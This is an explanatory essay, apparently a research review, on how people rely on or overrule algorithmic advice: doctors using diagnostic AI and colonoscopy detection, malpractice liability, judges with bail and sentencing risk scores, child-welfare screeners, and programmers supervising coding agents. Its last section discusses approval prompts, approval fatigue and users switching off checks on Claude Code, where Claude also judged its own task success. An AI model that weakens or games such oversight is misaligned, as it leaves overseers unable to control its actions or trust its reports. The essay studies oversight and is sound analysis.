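Doctors sometimes follow bad advice even when they do not think it is good. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, doctors tended to rate a model's biased responses neutral or negative, but their own answers often stayed the same or got worse after they read those responses. Showing them the model's reasoning did not help. Two experiments published in July 2026 suggest that doctors may keep trusting an AI even when results contradict it. Doctors had to decide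 whether to give an invented treatment to patients whom an AI had wrongly classified as more or less sensitive to it. They trusted the classification although they had the information to correct it, and in the second experiment they did not notice that the treatment never worked. According to Digital Health Insights, the researchers caution that the effect may be weaker in practice, particularly in specialties where doctors constantly adjust treatment.

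### Doctors who reject bad advice or gain from good advice

Other studies have found doctors far less easily swayed. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) put 38 intensive-care doctors in a mock ward with a mannequin, a chart, a monitor and a researcher playing the nurse. The doctors chose doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure for six simulated patients with sepsis. They then saw an AI's recommended doses and said whether they would stop the AI from giving those doses automatically. Two of the six recommendations were dangerously high or low.

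The doctors stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations, or 92% counting those they referred for a senior opinion. After one of the two unsafe recommendations, the nurse made up to three scripted attempts to change the doctor's mind, but doctors changed the dose only 5% of the time.

Several features of the study's design made it easier for the doctors to resist unsafe advice. They committed to a dose before seeing the AI's, were under no time pressure, and knew that nobody had yet tested the system on current patients. The unsafe doses were also extreme. The doctors might have missed subtler errors, and the researchers acknowledge that their definition of "unsafe" could overstate how often doctors would intervene.

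The doctors also stopped 29% of the safe recommendations. Since a third of the recommendations were unsafe, about 59% of their stops were justified. In a ward where one recommendation in 100 was unsafe, doctors who stopped safe and unsafe recommendations at the same rates would make about 35 unnecessary stops for each justified one. That might be acceptable if a stop takes a minute's thought and an unsafe dose could kill. It would be harder to sustain if each stop meant calling a senior doctor.

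AI advice can also improve doctors' decisions. Goh, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, showed 50 American doctors a video of an actor, either a white man or a Black woman, describing chest pain. The doctors answered four questions, saw or requested advice from GPT-4 after each, and could then revise their answers. Accuracy rose from 47% to 65% among doctors who saw the man and from 63% to 80% among those who saw the woman. Before the advice, only 12% answered the first question correctly, which meant choosing to give a full dose of aspirin and refer the patient to the emergency department.

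The study used a single case and had no comparison group that answered a second time without AI. When the researchers repeated the prompts in May 2024, newer versions of ChatGPT sometimes recommended an urgent stress test within two or three days instead of the emergency department. A doctor who had learned to trust the earlier advice would have had no obvious reason to expect this change.

The same doctor can benefit from good AI advice and be misled by bad advice. If good advice adds 10 points to a doctor's accuracy and bad advice takes away 20, the AI helps on average if fewer than a third of its recommendations are bad. By that standard, the trials with planted errors provide little evidence about whether doctors should use AI, because the researchers chose the error rate.

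Reliance can fall within a short study too. Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, showed 94 radiographers and students X-rays along with an AI's diagnoses. The AI had done well in the laboratory but was right on only 12 of the 21 examinations in the study. After only three examinations each, participants reported less trust in it than at the start.

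### What happens when the software is switched off

All of these experiments test what doctors do when given advice, but long use could also change what they can do without it. Pennic (2026), in *AMA Survey*, reports that over 80% of American doctors now use AI professionally, up from 38% in 2023, and that 88% are concerned about losing skills.

Colonoscopy is a good place to test this concern because clinics already count what each doctor finds. The doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and removes growths called polyps. The adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a type of polyp that can turn into cancer. AI systems mark possible polyps on the live video. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes two randomised trials in which these systems raised the rate, from 40.4% to 54.8% in one and from 20.3% to 29.1% in the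 other.

In August 2025, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues published a study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* of colonoscopies performed without AI at four Polish centres, before and after the centres began using it. HMP Global Learning Network reports that doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of these colonoscopies before and 22.4% after, a fall of 6 percentage points with a margin of error from 1.6 to 10.5. All the doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Omer Ahmad of University College London, quoted by Healthcare in Europe, called the findings the first real-world clinical evidence of deskilling.

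This evidence is weaker than a trial's because the researchers compared two periods instead of assigning doctors to use AI or not. They adjusted for patients' age and sex, but other differences between the patients, or changes at the centres, could explain part of the fall. The researchers told The Hospitalist they were surprised that the fall was larger at centres with higher initial detection rates. Chance alone tends to produce that pattern, because a centre that has had an unusually good few months will probably do worse in the next few, with or without AI.

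Letters to the journal disagreed about what the fall would mean if it were real. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argued that doctors may be moving their attention from spotting polyps to other parts of the job, such as exposing the whole bowel wall. They considered this harmful only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills needed when the AI is absent or wrong. Levartovsky and Kopylov, in another letter, were more worried. They cited an experiment in which doctors' eyes travelled a shorter distance across the image when AI was helping, which suggested that the doctors were waiting for its marks instead of searching.

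In their reply, the Polish researchers described their study as a source of hypotheses, not a definitive result. They pointed out that deskilling could make AI look better than it is. A doctor who found adenomas in 28% of patients before using AI, and finds them in 30% with it, has gained two percentage points. If the doctor's unaided rate has meanwhile dropped to 22%, a new trial comparing colonoscopies with and without AI will show a gain of eight points from AI.

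A Norwegian trial later tested the idea with a better design. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. Yuichi Mori also worked on the Polish study. The table shows how often the doctors found a polyp at least 5 mm across.

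| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 with at most 1,000 earlier colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Neither group was significantly better or worse afterwards than at the start. For the experienced doctors, who most resemble the Polish ones, the odds of finding a polyp after the AI was removed were between 24% lower and 12% higher than at the start. The Polish estimate was a 31% reduction. A loss that large is therefore unlikely, at least under the conditions of the Norwegian trial, but a smaller one is still possible.

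The trials also measured different things. In the first of the randomised trials that Sánchez describes, much of the AI's benefit came from adenomas of 5 mm or less. If doctors lose the habit of searching for the smallest growths, a count of polyps of 5 mm or more will mostly miss that change. Each Norwegian doctor performed between 69 and 312 colonoscopies with the AI, so the trial also cannot rule out a decline over several years of use.

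### Why lost skill makes overruling costlier

A decline in skill can increase deference even if the doctor's opinion of the system never changes. Take a yes-or-no diagnosis in which the doctor is right with probability *h* and the system with probability *a*, and assume that their errors are independent. When the two disagree, exactly one of them is right, and the probability that it is the doctor is

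*h*(1 − *a*) / [*h*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *h*)*a*].

If the system is right 90% of the time and the doctor 95%, the doctor is right in 68% of disagreements and should usually overrule the system. If the doctor's accuracy then slips to 85%, while the system's accuracy and the doctor's trust in it stay the same, that figure drops to 39% and the doctor should usually defer to the system.

Checking also becomes less worthwhile as doctors lose skill. If a doctor used to catch 80% of the system's errors and now catches 40%, the system must make errors twice as often to justify the same effort. If each check also takes longer, the error rate needed to justify it is higher still.

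In Aghion and Tirole's model, a boss hands over real authority when the subordinate improves, whereas here the doctor, who is in the boss's position, has become less skilled. Deferring more is then the right response and not over-reliance, but patients have still lost a safeguard. The decline can reinforce itself, since leaving cases to the system gives the doctor less practice.

To prevent this, van de Sande and colleagues recommend regular practice with the AI switched off and separate records of how well doctors perform with and without it. But if the gains in the two randomised trials carried over to ordinary clinics, doctors would find adenomas in 9 to 14 fewer patients for every 100 colonoscopies done without AI. Simulated practice, also suggested in the letter, would avoid this, though doctors might search a recording less carefully than they would a patient.

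### When agreeing is the safer course

Even a doctor whose skills haven't declined may hesitate to overrule an AI if its output could later be used as evidence in court. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes a study led by Michael Bernstein in which more than 1,300 members of the public acted as jurors in hypothetical malpractice cases. In one case, a radiologist had missed bleeding in a patient's brain.

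The radiologist missed the same bleed in every version of the case. When the case did not mention AI, 56% of the jurors sided with the patient. When an AI had also missed the bleed, half did, a difference that could easily be chance. When the AI had found the bleed and the radiologist had disagreed with it, almost three-quarters sided with the patient.

This is a version of the extra penalty for overriding in McLaughlin and Spiess's model. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* quotes Grayson Baird, who worked on the research, as saying, "If you disagree with AI and you're wrong, this will be used against you." A radiologist who worries only about lawsuits might, without AI, order a follow-up scan whenever the chance of a bleed is above 4%. If every missed bleed leads to a trial, raising the share of hostile jurors from 56% to 75% lowers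 that threshold to about 3%. An AI's flag is also evidence of a bleed, so some extra scans would be justified anyway. But a radiologist who has taken the flag into account and still puts the chance at 3.5% now orders a scan for legal reasons alone. Agreeing with a false alarm seldom leads to a lawsuit, but the patient bears the worry and discomfort of more tests.

Hospitals can reduce the penalty. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* reports a second experiment by the same group, in which 282 mock jurors considered a case where the AI had correctly flagged a bleed. When the radiologist had read the scan only once, after seeing the AI's result, 74.7% of jurors sided with the patient, compared with 52.9% when the radiologist had read it both before and after. Recording an opinion before seeing the AI's result would also let a hospital measure how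 often its radiologists abandon a correct answer, though a second reading takes time. In Bernstein's first study, when the AI and the radiologist had both missed the bleed, telling jurors how often the AI wrongly cleared a scan reduced the share who sided against the radiologist from half to a third.

Doctors face a different pressure when an AI recommends a treatment, because jurors also care whether the treatment is standard. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, asked American adults about a cancer patient harmed by chemotherapy. The AI had recommended either the standard dose or one five times as large, and the doctor had accepted or rejected its advice. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence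 Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the study in the United States and extended it to Germany, where court-appointed experts strongly influence malpractice cases.

| Dose given | Did the AI recommend it? | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults, 2023 | German doctors, 2023–24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Yes | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard | No | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
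| Nonstandard | Yes | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Nonstandard | No | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

A doctor whose AI recommends the standard dose is clearly safer accepting it. When the AI recommends the unusual dose, rejecting it in favour of standard care gives no significant protection in any of the four groups. Legal scholars had instead expected the law's preference for standard care to deter doctors from following unusual advice.

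Tobia and colleagues predicted that the incentive to accept AI advice would grow as more doctors used AI. The American figures show no such increase so far. For either dose, the AI's support added 1.22 points to the rating in 2020 and 0.42 in 2023. This decline may not be real, because the two studies recruited people through different companies and excluded participants by different rules.

None of these participants heard expert witnesses or deliberated with other jurors, and real cases are still rare. In KevinMD's *Why AI has outpaced medical malpractice law and what to do* (2026), Richard Anderson, who runs the largest doctor-owned malpractice insurer in the United States, says he has seen almost no lawsuits related to AI. He still considers it legally risky to depart from standard care on an AI's advice. He also discusses what doctors should document each time they override a recommendation.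 If doctors must explain why they override the AI but not why they agree with it, the paperwork gives them a reason to agree, however juries would rule.

### Good advice that doctors leave unused

Despite these pressures, doctors often give AI too little weight. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, had professional radiologists make diagnoses with and without an AI's predictions, and with and without the patient's history. The history improved their diagnoses, but the AI's predictions did not consistently do so, because the radiologists gave them too little weight relative to their own judgement.

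A radiologist who underweights an AI's finding can judge a patient probably healthy when the evidence points to disease. Suppose the radiologist puts the chance of disease at 20%, or odds of one to four, and the AI then reports a finding that is nine times as likely in a patient with the disease as in one without it. If that finding is independent of what the radiologist has already seen, the odds become nine to four, a 69% chance. A radiologist who gives the finding half its proper weight multiplies the odds by three instead of nine and arrives at 43%.

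Agarwal and colleagues found a second mistake that can work in the opposite direction. Radiologists treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own, although both came largely from the same image. If the same shadow on the scan influenced both predictions, their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Given these two mistakes, the researchers concluded that it would usually be better to assign a case to either the AI or a radiologist than to have a radiologist use the AI's prediction.

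In a trial of GPT-4, general doctors also gained little from the model's better reasoning. Sánchez reports that doctors who could use the model scored 76% for their reasoning about written cases, doctors with only conventional resources scored 74%, and the model alone scored 92%. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that doctors with access spent slightly less time on each case, but that difference could have been due to chance. Some of the gap between these doctors and the model alone may reflect how they questioned it rather than distrust of its answers. Written cases also favour the model, because someone has already collected and selected the relevant facts.

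These findings don't contradict the other experiments, in which wrong advice made doctors less accurate. A radiologist who gives an AI half the weight it deserves will still move towards its answer when that answer is wrong. A drop in accuracy after wrong advice therefore shows only that the doctor gave the AI some weight. To show that the doctor relied on it too much, researchers would also need to know how often the AI is right in that doctor's ordinary work.

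Fear of being sued for overriding an accurate AI could improve the decisions of radiologists who give its advice too little weight. But the same fear would give them a reason to keep agreeing with the AI if a new scanner or a different mix of patients later made it less accurate.

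## Judges and child-welfare screeners who overrule risk scores

American judges often overrule the risk scores that states give them. They normally can't be sued over their bail or sentencing decisions, whereas a radiologist who overrules an AI and misses a bleed may have to explain that choice to a jury. Researchers who followed judges in Kentucky and Virginia for several years after a reform found that the scores' influence faded, which suggests that deference doesn't always grow with use.

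### Bail in Kentucky

After an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant will wait for trial at home or in jail, and may require money bail as a condition of release. Kentucky has had some kind of algorithm to help with this decision since the 1970s, but judges used it inconsistently. A 2011 law required them to consider a risk score. It also made release without money bail the default for defendants at low or moderate risk, though judges could decide otherwise.

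Megan Stevenson, a law professor, studied more than a million Kentucky criminal cases to measure the law's effects. Stevenson and Doleac (2018) report that the share of low- and moderate-risk defendants released before trial rose from 63% to 67%. If judges had followed the default every time, the share would have risen by 37 percentage points. Within a couple of years, the release rate had fallen below its level before the law.

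The law had a larger effect on money bail. According to The Intercept (2020), the share of all defendants released without posting bail rose by 13 points in the first months, and by more among those at low or moderate risk. By the beginning of 2016, more than half of that gain had disappeared. "Judges were going back to their prior ways," Stevenson said. Among low- and moderate-risk defendants, release of any kind rose by only 4 points, so more than two-thirds of those initially spared bail would probably have paid it and gone home anyway.

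Albright studied the same reform and found that the recommendation made judges substantially more lenient in cases near the cut-off. The two studies are compatible if judges responded to the recommendation at first and then gradually returned to their earlier practice. But release rates alone can't show how much of their later fall came from judges ignoring the score, because the mix of defendants may also have changed.

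Statewide averages also hide large differences between judges. Some released more than 70% of low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail, while others released almost none. The median judge released 37% of them this way, and so overruled the default in nearly two-thirds of cases.

Whether this low reliance was warranted depends on how bad it is to jail someone who would have behaved well. Kentucky's legislature wanted fewer people in jail, and by its standards judges relied on the score too little. A judge who cared more about preventing crime could reasonably have released fewer people, but that concern would not justify treating similar defendants differently. De-Arteaga and colleagues describe an earlier analysis by Albright, which found that judges overrode low and moderate scores more often for Black defendants than for white ones.

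### Sentencing in Virginia

In 1994 Virginia abolished parole and lengthened sentences for violent crimes. To free up prison beds, it set a goal of keeping 25% of nonviolent offenders out of jail or prison and developed a risk score to choose them. From July 2002, courts statewide used the score for people convicted of drug, theft or fraud offences who would otherwise have faced jail or prison. The score added up points for characteristics such as age, sex, employment and criminal record to predict whether someone would be convicted of another felony within three years. If the total was low enough, a ticked box on the judge's cover sheet recommended "diversion", which meant probation or, for people facing prison, a shorter term in a local jail.

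Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, compared people whose scores fell just on either side of the cut-off for diversion. Judges did pay attention to the score, since people who barely qualified were 6 percentage points less likely to be locked up and their sentences were about 23% shorter. But fewer than half of the people recommended for diversion received it, and judges appeared to use the scores less over time. Stevenson and Doleac take this decline as a sign that judges did not find the scores useful.

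The reform did not reduce the number of nonviolent offenders behind bars, because judges became stricter with high-risk defendants as they became more lenient with low-risk ones. Stevenson and Doleac also found no robust evidence that it reduced crime, even though judges were now locking up people who were more likely to reoffend.

This was partly because judges went easier on young people. Young adults reoffend more often, so they get higher scores, but courts have long treated youth as a reason for leniency. The incarceration rate for young defendants rose by 4 points relative to older ones, when it would have risen by 15 if judges had followed every recommendation. A judge who gives a 20-year-old probation despite a high score may consider the defendant less to blame, so this kind of override is not under-reliance.

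The score was also a weak predictor. Even the model Stevenson and Doleac built themselves under ideal conditions explained less than 3% of the variation in reoffending. A judge could still make good use of such a score. For example, a score that divided people into two equal groups with reoffending rates of 8% and 20% would explain only about 3% of the variation.

According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, Stevenson and Doleac estimated in a later simulation that following all the diversion recommendations would have reduced incarceration and shortened sentences but slightly increased reoffending. Virginia's legislature might have welcomed that trade-off. However, the simulation assumed that people whom judges had locked up would have reoffended as often as released people with the same score. If judges had noticed warning signs that the score missed, following the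 recommendations would have led to more crime than the simulation estimated.

### A randomised trial in Wisconsin

In a before-and-after comparison, other changes in the courts can be mistaken for the effect of a score. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) avoided this problem with a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. The trial tested the Public Safety Assessment, which uses a defendant's age and criminal history to score the risk of missed court dates, new crimes and new violent crimes. A separate set of rules turns these scores into a recommendation about bail. Court staff calculated the scores for every case but gave them to the judge only if the case number was even.

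The table shows the preliminary results for 1,891 cases. A signature bond lets a defendant go home on a written promise to return.

| | Judge did not see the assessment | Judge saw the assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| Signature bond | 74.8% | 74.4% |
| Cash bail up to $1,000 | 14.0% | 13.7% |
| Cash bail above $1,000 | 11.2% | 11.9% |
| Missed a court date | 29.3% | 29.7% |
| New crime | 28.0% | 27.3% |

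Opposite changes in different groups could still produce similar totals. Signature bonds went to 79% of women without the assessment and 84% with it, and to 74% of men without it and 72% with it. Imai and colleagues treat the differences between men and women as suggestive at most.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a 2025 analysis in which Ben-Michael and colleagues found that judges in the trial who saw the recommendations followed them 70% of the time. But decisions were almost the same without the assessment, so judges probably would have agreed with most of the recommendations anyway.

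The same analysis found that the assessment did not make judges more accurate. On its own, it would have made more mistakes than the judges, partly because it recommended cash bail for too many people who would not have reoffended. Judges in Dane County therefore seem to have been right to rely on it little.

University admissions officers were equally hard to influence. In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) built two similarly accurate models that scored applicants to a selective American university. The models placed more than 70% of applicants in different tenths of the ranking. For each of 19,545 applications, the researchers randomly chose which model's score to show admissions officers. Showing the more favourable score did not meaningfully raise an applicant's chance of admission. The university had introduced the scores only to help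 staff decide where to direct their attention. The experiment covered a single year, so it can't show whether the scores would gain influence later.

### Which judges improve on the algorithm

Long use alone does not seem to be enough to make judges defer to an algorithm. The city studied in *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (Angelova and colleagues, NBER, 2024) had given bail judges an algorithm's recommendations since the mid-2000s, although it had updated the tool several times. Between late 2016 and early 2020, its judges still overrode 12% of the recommendations to release a defendant and 54% of the recommendations to detain one.

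To judge these overrides, the researchers had to estimate how detained defendants would have behaved if released. Because the court assigned cases to judges more or less at random, the researchers could base this estimate partly on the outcomes of lenient judges' cases, which include many released defendants whom strict judges would have detained.

The researchers then compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 80 of 100 defendants, they asked how many of the 80 the algorithm ranked safest would have missed court or been arrested again. This comparison separates skill from leniency. A judge who ranks defendants exactly as the algorithm does will match its results, even if that judge prefers to release more of them, while a judge who ranks them less accurately will do worse.

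On average, judges' overrides raised the rate of misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% could have achieved a lower misconduct rate by choosing their overrides at random.

The judges who beat the algorithm overrode it about as often as the other judges did, and for defendants who looked similar on paper. They seemed to make better use of information the algorithm lacked. In a survey, they reported giving more weight to mental health, drug use and whether a defendant could afford bail, while the less accurate judges reported giving more weight to demographic factors such as race. The less accurate judges were also more likely to have worked in law enforcement.

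Unrelated cases influenced the less accurate judges too. After they heard a case in which someone on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent crime, their release rate for other defendants fell by about 12 percentage points within two working periods. The judges who beat the algorithm showed no such reaction.

Most judges in this city therefore relied on the algorithm too little, if the only goal was to prevent misconduct. The law there required them to consider only that goal, so they had less justification than judges in Virginia for pursuing others. But a rule against overrides would also stop the most skilled tenth of judges from improving on the algorithm.

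These results seem to conflict with those from Wisconsin, where the judges did better than the assessment, but the two studies made different comparisons. Angelova and colleagues held the release rate fixed and tested only how well the algorithm ranked defendants. The Wisconsin analysis also counted the harm from recommending cash bail too often. A tool can rank people well and still recommend too much detention. A judge using such a tool should trust its ranking but apply a more lenient cut-off.

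### Why deference did not build up

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi reviewed research on risk scores in criminal courts and found that the scores had at most modest effects on judges' decisions, with no sign of over-reliance. They call for more studies that track overrides over time. The evidence that reliance declined comes mainly from Kentucky and Virginia, and other courts could differ.

Judges and screeners may overrule risk scores partly because a score never builds up the clean record that makes people complacent. Software that reads payslips can be right hundreds of times in a row. But if people labelled "low risk" have a 10% chance of misconduct, a judge who releases them will see misconduct in about one case in ten, even if the score is perfectly calibrated.

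Judges also never learn how the people they detained would have behaved. If a judge releases 60 of 100 defendants whom the score rated low risk, and six get into trouble, the score looks too lenient. The judge never sees that 36 of the 40 detained would have caused no trouble. In the chatbot experiments by Jones and colleagues, an adviser's record mattered much more when people learned the right answers. Judges may get too little feedback to learn that a score deserves more trust, or that their own overrides are poor. This could explain why, in the city Angelova and colleagues studied, the judges who beat the algorithm had no more years of experience than the others.

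Political pressure gives judges another reason to reject lenient recommendations. Kentucky's trial judges must win elections, and Virginia's need the legislature to reappoint them. Stevenson and Doleac note that voters are thought to punish a judge for releasing someone who then commits a crime, but may not notice when a judge jails someone who posed no danger.

McLaughlin and Spiess's model of recommendations shows how blame could limit a score's influence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a judge counts jailing a harmless person as a loss of 1 and releasing someone who offends as a loss of 9. The judge should release anyone whose risk is below 10%. If an official recommendation to release reduces the blame on the judge, the loss of 9 might fall to 6, which raises the threshold to about 14%. The recommendation then affects only defendants whose risk is between 10% and 14%. If the public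 still blames judges when a "low-risk" defendant offends, judges may stop expecting the recommendation to protect them, and the threshold will gradually return to 10%. This might have happened in Kentucky, though nobody has tested it.

Elections can also temporarily increase deference. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct barely changed. Such a brief shift is unlikely to reflect anything the judges had learned about the algorithm's accuracy.

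New Jersey shows that reform can succeed when judges have different incentives. The state introduced risk scores as part of a broad change to its bail system, and its jail population fell sharply. Stevenson and Doleac point out that the governor appoints the state's judges and that two successive governors supported the reform. But the reform included much more than the scores, so the fall in the jail population doesn't show that judges deferred to them.

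Judges also seem to comply more when departing from a recommendation takes effort. In Virginia, judges who sentence someone outside the range in the state's guidelines have to explain why in writing, and since 2009 their compliance has been part of the review for reappointment. About 80% of sentences comply. A low risk score added diversion to the list of acceptable sentences but left the usual jail term on it, so a judge could ignore the recommendation without having to explain why. The median judge diverted only about 40% of the people recommended for diversion. The gap is only suggestive, because the two percentages measure different things and prosecutors shape many sentences through plea deals.

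Some judges ignore a risk score because it gives them almost no information. Pruss (2023), in *Ghosting the Machine*, interviewed 23 people in Pennsylvania's courts, including 15 judges, about a sentencing tool the state introduced in July 2020. Judges overwhelmingly ignored it, and some called it "useless" or "a waste of time". The state's own early analysis found no effect on sentences.

Pruss argues that distrust of algorithms doesn't explain this, because even strong supporters of risk assessment disliked the tool. After years of public criticism, the state's sentencing commission had removed the tool's most controversial features. The final version showed judges no score, only the words "Additional Information" if a defendant's risk was low or high, and "NA" if it was in between. "Additional Information" was meant to prompt the judge to order a report on the defendant's background. But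 because it appeared for both low-risk and high-risk defendants, a judge could not tell from it whether to be more lenient or harsher.

Pruss also blames poor communication with judges and differences in local practice. A judge in a county that orders a background report in almost every case gains nothing from a suggestion to order one. Only 17% of the judges Pruss approached agreed to take part, and they were probably more familiar with risk tools than most, so other judges may have used the tool even less. Judges were mostly reasonable to ignore the tool, because it gave them so little information.

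### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

Child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, were more willing to use a score. When someone calls the county's hotline to report abuse or neglect, a call worker decides whether to send an investigator. In August 2016 the county began giving these workers a score from 1 to 20 that reflected the predicted chance that a child would be removed from home or that someone would call about the child again. If the predicted risk of removal was high enough, the software labelled the investigation "mandatory", and the worker needed a supervisor's approval to decline it.

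Staff changed their decisions as soon as the tool arrived. De-Arteaga and colleagues looked at cases that a correctly calculated score would have labelled mandatory. Workers investigated 58% of these cases before the tool and 71% afterwards, and the increase persisted through the end of the data in December 2017. The county still investigated about 45% of cases overall, so workers had shifted their attention towards the riskier families.

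During this period, a fault made the software treat some of its inputs as zero. A family with a long history of contact with child-welfare services could therefore appear to have none. Most scores were correct or nearly correct, but some were much too low. The fault let the researchers see how workers responded to wrong scores without deliberately showing them false ones, which would have been unethical.

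Workers often made the decision that the correct score would have supported. Among cases shown with a score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher, compared with about 30% of the others. For cases that should have been labelled mandatory, the score shown made little difference to how often workers investigated, even when it was more than 12 points too low. These investigations also seem to have been worthwhile. Among the families visited after a shown score between 11 and 15, social workers opened a case for more than half of those whose score had been too low, compared with 15% of the others.

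Call workers could do this because they heard the caller's account and could open the county's records, which still contained the correct family history. They had also learned to read those records before the score existed. The judges in Pruss's study also had other information, but their tool gave them no risk estimate to compare with it.

The call workers may not have realised that the scores were wrong. The software did not show which facts went into a score, so a worker who saw a low score and a troubling history might have given more weight to the history. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that showing the inputs could have helped staff find the fault, but it could also have discouraged them from opening the original records.

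Workers were less successful at resisting scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of all cases labelled mandatory and 57% of those labelled mandatory because of the fault. Some of the mistaken labels probably led to needless investigations, although a family whose correct score fell just below the threshold might have warranted a visit anyway. Needing a supervisor's approval may also have discouraged workers from closing these cases.

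The screeners' partial reliance on the score seems largely warranted. The share of investigations that led social workers to open a new case rose from 18% to 21% after the county adopted the tool, and workers still caught many of its errors. Their discretion also reduced racial differences. Cheng and colleagues, cited by Lee and colleagues, estimated that the gap in investigation rates between Black and white children would have been 20% if the county had followed the algorithm alone. The gap was 9% with workers making the decisions.

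De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether workers hired after the tool's introduction would do as well. Someone who has always had the score might never become as good at reading the records, and would then be less likely to notice when a low score doesn't fit the family's history.

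## Programmers who let coding agents act without approval

The call workers in Allegheny County saw a risk score but still made each decision themselves. A coding agent acts on its own choices unless a programmer stops it. Once the programmer gives it a task, such as fixing a bug, the agent reads and edits files, runs commands and tests, and uses the results to choose its next step. Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) analysed 13 million sessions from June 2026 with one such agent, GitHub Copilot. The agent called a language model 761 million times, or nearly 60 times per session, and ran tools about as often, while users gave instructions only occasionally.

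An approval prompt pauses this loop and shows the programmer the next command or file change, such as installing a package or deleting a folder. The programmer then decides whether to allow it. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, showed these prompts by default until August 2026, although programmers could permanently allow certain commands or turn the prompts off.

### More automatic approval and more interruptions

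Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compared users who had signed up after 19 September 2025 by how many sessions they had completed. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with about ten sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops. Anthropic interprets this to mean that people stop approving each step and instead watch the agent, intervening when something goes wrong.

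The rise in interruptions is weaker evidence of watchfulness than it seems. A programmer can stop the agent by refusing a prompt, but must interrupt it if prompts are off. Anthropic later reported that users refuse about 3% of prompts. At that rate, someone who sees three prompts in a turn will refuse at least one in about 9% of turns. If Anthropic did not count refusals as interruptions, experienced users may be stopping the agent no more often than before. Most interruptions also had reasons other than a mistake. When Anthropic used Claude to classify the reasons, 32% of interruptions were to provide missing technical context or corrections, and 17% were because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

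Data from outside Anthropic partly support the idea that users stay involved. *SWE-chat* (2026) found that people interrupted Claude Code in 3.5% to 5.2% of turns and asked for corrections after about 46% of their prompts. But it found that the agent stopped to ask for clarification less often than users interrupted it, whereas Anthropic had found the opposite. The two studies may have covered different kinds of users and projects.

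Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile of the agent's turn length also rose, from under 25 minutes to over 45, while the median stayed at around 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile then fell somewhat after mid-January, as the number of users doubled. Because the increase was smooth across model releases, Anthropic suggests that growing trust and more ambitious tasks contributed to it.

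Anthropic concludes that models can handle more autonomy than people give them, which would make this a case of under-reliance. It cites an estimate by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete half of the tasks that take a person nearly five hours. Anthropic acknowledges that this figure measures task difficulty, not how long the agent runs. An agent that fails half the time is worth leaving alone only if its failures are minor and easy to spot.

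### Earned trust, fatigue or a different mix of users

The best evidence that programmers' trust was earned comes from Anthropic's staff. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while average human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. If the agent improved that much, staff were right to supervise it less. However, Claude judged whether each task had succeeded, and a doubling could mean a rise from 20% to 40% or from 45% to 90%. Staff may also have intervened less only because there was less to correct. Anthropic's customers may use the agent for different work, and the study gives figures on their automatic approvals but no matching success rates.

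A second explanation is that programmers get tired of approval prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of prompts and describes an "approval fatigue" in which they stop paying close attention. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the share at 97%. A high approval rate does not prove fatigue, because the approved commands may be harmless. Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude proposed, so they were not agreeing to everything. But plans involve choices on which reasonable people differ, whereas most commands are routine.

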